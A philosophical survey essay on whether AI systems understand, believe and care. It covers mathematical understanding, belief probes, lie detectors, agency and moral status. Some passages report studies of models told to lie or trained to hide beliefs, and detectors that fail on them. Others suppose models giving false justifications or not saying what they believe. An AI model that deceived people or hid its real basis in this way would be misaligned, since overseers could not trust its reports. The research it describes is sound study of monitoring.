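One response is to limit the requirement to subjects such as coconuts and the weather. Understanding mathematics could then consist in mastering its inferences, as Brandom is said to think. Another response is to require states about the subject matter, whatever it is, but allow something other than causation to connect them to it. Structure is a good candidate. Newman objected that structure alone doesn't determine which objects a map represents. His objection is less worrying for numbers, because there may be nothing more to being the number 7 than coming between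 6 and 8 and standing in other such relations. So the network that learned to add by placing numbers around a circle arguably has states about those numbers.

Selection can also work without contact with mathematical objects. The proof checker Lean rejects invalid steps, so training a model on Lean's results could give the model's states the function of tracking validity. Chen and colleagues make a similar adjustment for agents in virtual environments, requiring contact with virtual objects rather than with the external world.

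The restated requirement allows something other than causal contact to connect a state to its object. Sceptics therefore need to do more than point out that a text-only model has never encountered the things it writes about. They would have to explain why representing physical things requires a causal link when representing numbers does not.

A system might produce a proof without understanding it, even if the system's states are about the right objects. Someone who understands a proof can say which assumptions it needs, what would go wrong without them, and where else the idea might work. Lean can confirm every step without being able to do any of this. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, he reported both that Lean had certified it and that human experts had gone through and understood it. The second fact would be redundant if having a certified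 proof were the same as understanding it.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted rules for 2027 that reflect this distinction. Its program committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. The rule makes sense only if someone can have a correct proof without understanding it. But it tests the human author's understanding through their performance in explaining the work. By that standard, an AI system that explained its proof well and answered new questions about it would be a good candidate for understanding it.

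### Beliefs or usable information?

A system that proves a theorem can use information, but it may not believe anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Yildirim and Paul credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions without a grounded, conceptual understanding. Lin accepts that models can use information appropriately across tasks but denies that they have unified beliefs. Whether a system has beliefs matters for accounts that treat understanding as a kind of knowledge, because philosophers usually take knowledge to involve belief. Chen and colleagues suggest that such accounts could be extended to representations that aren't beliefs.

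With people, we can measure belief by offering money. Suppose we ask someone for the probability x of rain, and pay 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely can expect 79 cents for saying 0.7, 75 cents for saying 0.5, and 70 cents for saying 1, so honesty pays best. But a language model can't receive the money, and it isn't clear that it would want it. For this reason, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false. They set four conditions for calling such a state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

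- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about things the model should know.
- Coherence: it respects logic and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence. A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false.
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to write. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should start recommending something else, such as a newspaper.

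Accuracy alone is a poor test, as Herrmann and Levinstein had found in earlier work. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes to detect whether a model was processing a true or a false sentence, but none of their sentences contained negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even for probes trained on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently picked up some feature of the original sentences other than truth, such as being both true and easy to check online.

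The model may have had beliefs despite this result, since the researchers may have looked for them in the wrong way. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is partly a matter of what is useful to researchers. A model might track truth differently for different subjects, and then it would have beliefs in some sense but no single state that marks truth.

Newer methods haven't solved the problem. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 models that had been told to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. Cooney also tested them on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, which researchers verified from the reasoning the models wrote before answering. The detectors that used internal activity or output probabilities did much worse on these models. Only a detector that read the written reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of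 82%, partly because the verification favoured beliefs that appeared in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world, because their inner states carry information about it, mirror some of its structure, support reasoning, influence what the models write, and arose through a process of selection. But beliefs must also combine with desires to produce action, and they find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models' representations do this. Coding agents, the most promising case, divide a large job into parts, write and test programs, and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the error is in a certain file and wants to fix it.

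Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications. The user sets the agent's goals, the agent starts each session without memories of earlier ones, and its behaviour seems to come from a patchwork of training and instructions. The first seems the least serious, since employees also pursue goals that others set. The patchwork is harder to dismiss, because a slight change in a prompt can make a model behave very differently. One reply is that every conversation produces a new agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that the model has a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. The second reply could be true, but without an independent way to find out what the model believes, we could count any inconsistency as a lie.

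Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think we can attribute beliefs to a chatbot without examining its internal workings. According to Millière and Buckner, they start from the observation that chatbots answer questions and argue that answering is a coherent action only if it comes with beliefs and intentions. Any justification for saying that a chatbot answers would then also justify saying that it has beliefs, and sceptics would have to explain why the ordinary description is false. But people would also have said that Blockhead was answering their questions until they learned about its lookup table. The argument therefore gives us a reason to attribute beliefs to a chatbot, but facts about how it works could still defeat that reason.

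List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, also relies on explanation, counting a system as an intentional agent if there are good explanatory reasons to view it as one. List adds that a system made of mindless parts can still be an intentional agent, since human beings consist of mindless cells.

David Chalmers wants researchers to make such attributions more precise by keeping a log of a system's attitudes over time, as The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* explains. For a chess program, the log might record that it has the goal of winning, judges with confidence 0.8 that moving its queen to a certain square will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. Such a log would contain more than a list of active concepts. Knowing that the concept of war is active in a system doesn't tell us whether the system believes a war is happening or is trying to start one.

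A complete log would be impossible, because a system could have infinitely many attitudes, but Chalmers thinks a partial one is feasible. The existing methods he discusses mostly detect belief-like states, and some work only for particular prompts. Millière and Buckner report that he looks for "generalized" attitudes, which leave out features specific to human minds. Someone who thinks models have only usable information could accept the log but object to calling its entries beliefs.

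### Does anything have to matter to the system?

Some philosophers think that even accurate representations that guide behaviour are not enough for understanding. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished "reckoning", which computers do very well, from "judgment". For Smith, judgment requires a commitment to the world itself, so a system has to distinguish how it represents things from how they are, and care about getting them right. Suppose a navigation program shows a bridge that collapsed last year. The error matters to the driver but not to the program. An agent that compared its map with a camera image and corrected the map would meet part of Smith's demand, but he could still ask whether the truth mattered to the agent or only to the people who built it.

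In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) trace this kind of caring to biology. Their argument is mainly about consciousness, but they extend it to understanding and agency. An organism constantly rebuilds itself and dies if it stops, so hunger matters to it without anyone assigning hunger a value. They draw on Mark Bickhard's view that a representation is correct if acting on it helps the organism maintain itself, and incorrect if it doesn't. This standard is like Millikan's, except that it depends on the organism's own survival rather than its ancestors'.

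Bishop and Nasuto don't think cameras and motors are enough to give a machine understanding. They call a conventional robot a "tin-can" machine with no interest in its own existence. They say that even a mobile robot that Nasuto and colleagues connected to living rat neurons in a dish showed no sign of agency or understanding. They take this to show that living tissue isn't enough unless the whole system maintains itself. But a small culture of neurons also lacks most of what a rat's brain can do, so the experiment doesn't show that self-maintenance is what was missing. Bishop and Nasuto leave open the possibility that an artificial system with the right physical organisation could be conscious.

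*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) makes a related argument from Martin Heidegger's idea of care. It responds to the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who remarked on patients with brain damage who deliberate endlessly because nothing matters to them. Sutskever suggests that emotion helps people choose, as a "value function" that scores options might help a machine. The paper argues that a machine could copy this function without the mortality and stakes that give emotion its substance. This concedes that a machine could get better at choosing without caring about anything, so the argument doesn't limit how competent a machine could become.

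*Asymmetric Communication* also says that a language model has no stake in a conversation, but connects this with accountability to other people rather than survival.

Mathematics is a problem for the biological version. A false lemma might help a mathematician earn a living when a true one would not, so helping an organism survive seems to be the wrong standard for whether a mathematical thought is correct. Defenders could say that this standard applies only to basic representations and that others build on them, but they would then have to explain why a machine couldn't acquire the others by a different route. The argument from stakes is more persuasive about whether anything is good or bad for a system than about whether the system understands a proof.

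### Trust, monitoring and moral status

Which account matters in practice depends partly on what a system is for. Chen and colleagues suggest that ability is what counts for a tool, and inner structure for a system that scientists study to learn about intelligence. For a therapist or a companion, history and experience may matter too. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists judging whether an AI system understands anxiety, one by its inner states, one by its test scores, one by its history and one by its experience. The scientists could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to let the system treat patients.

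Test scores can also mislead people about how far to trust a machine. A high score on the bar exam is good evidence that a law graduate can practise, because in people it tends to come with other knowledge and experience. GPT-4 scored in the top 10%, but Chen and colleagues warn that the same inference may not hold for an AI system.

Measuring a model's beliefs could help people monitor it. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates and justifies its recommendations. The reasons it gives might not be its actual basis for them, and it might be relying on race or gender. A reliable measure of its beliefs could help expose this and detect deception. But they think that in some settings people may be able to trust a system without looking inside it, as long as it reliably indicates how uncertain it is.

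Goldstein and Levinstein note that worries about AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with humanity's usually assume that the systems have goals and a view of how to achieve them. If there are serious obstacles to either, making the systems safe may require a different approach. Whether AI systems have goals also bears on their moral status. On one important view, harming someone means frustrating their desires, so people might be able to wrong a system that had desires. Goldstein and Levinstein add that moral status may require more, such as consciousness, which tests for belief don't measure.
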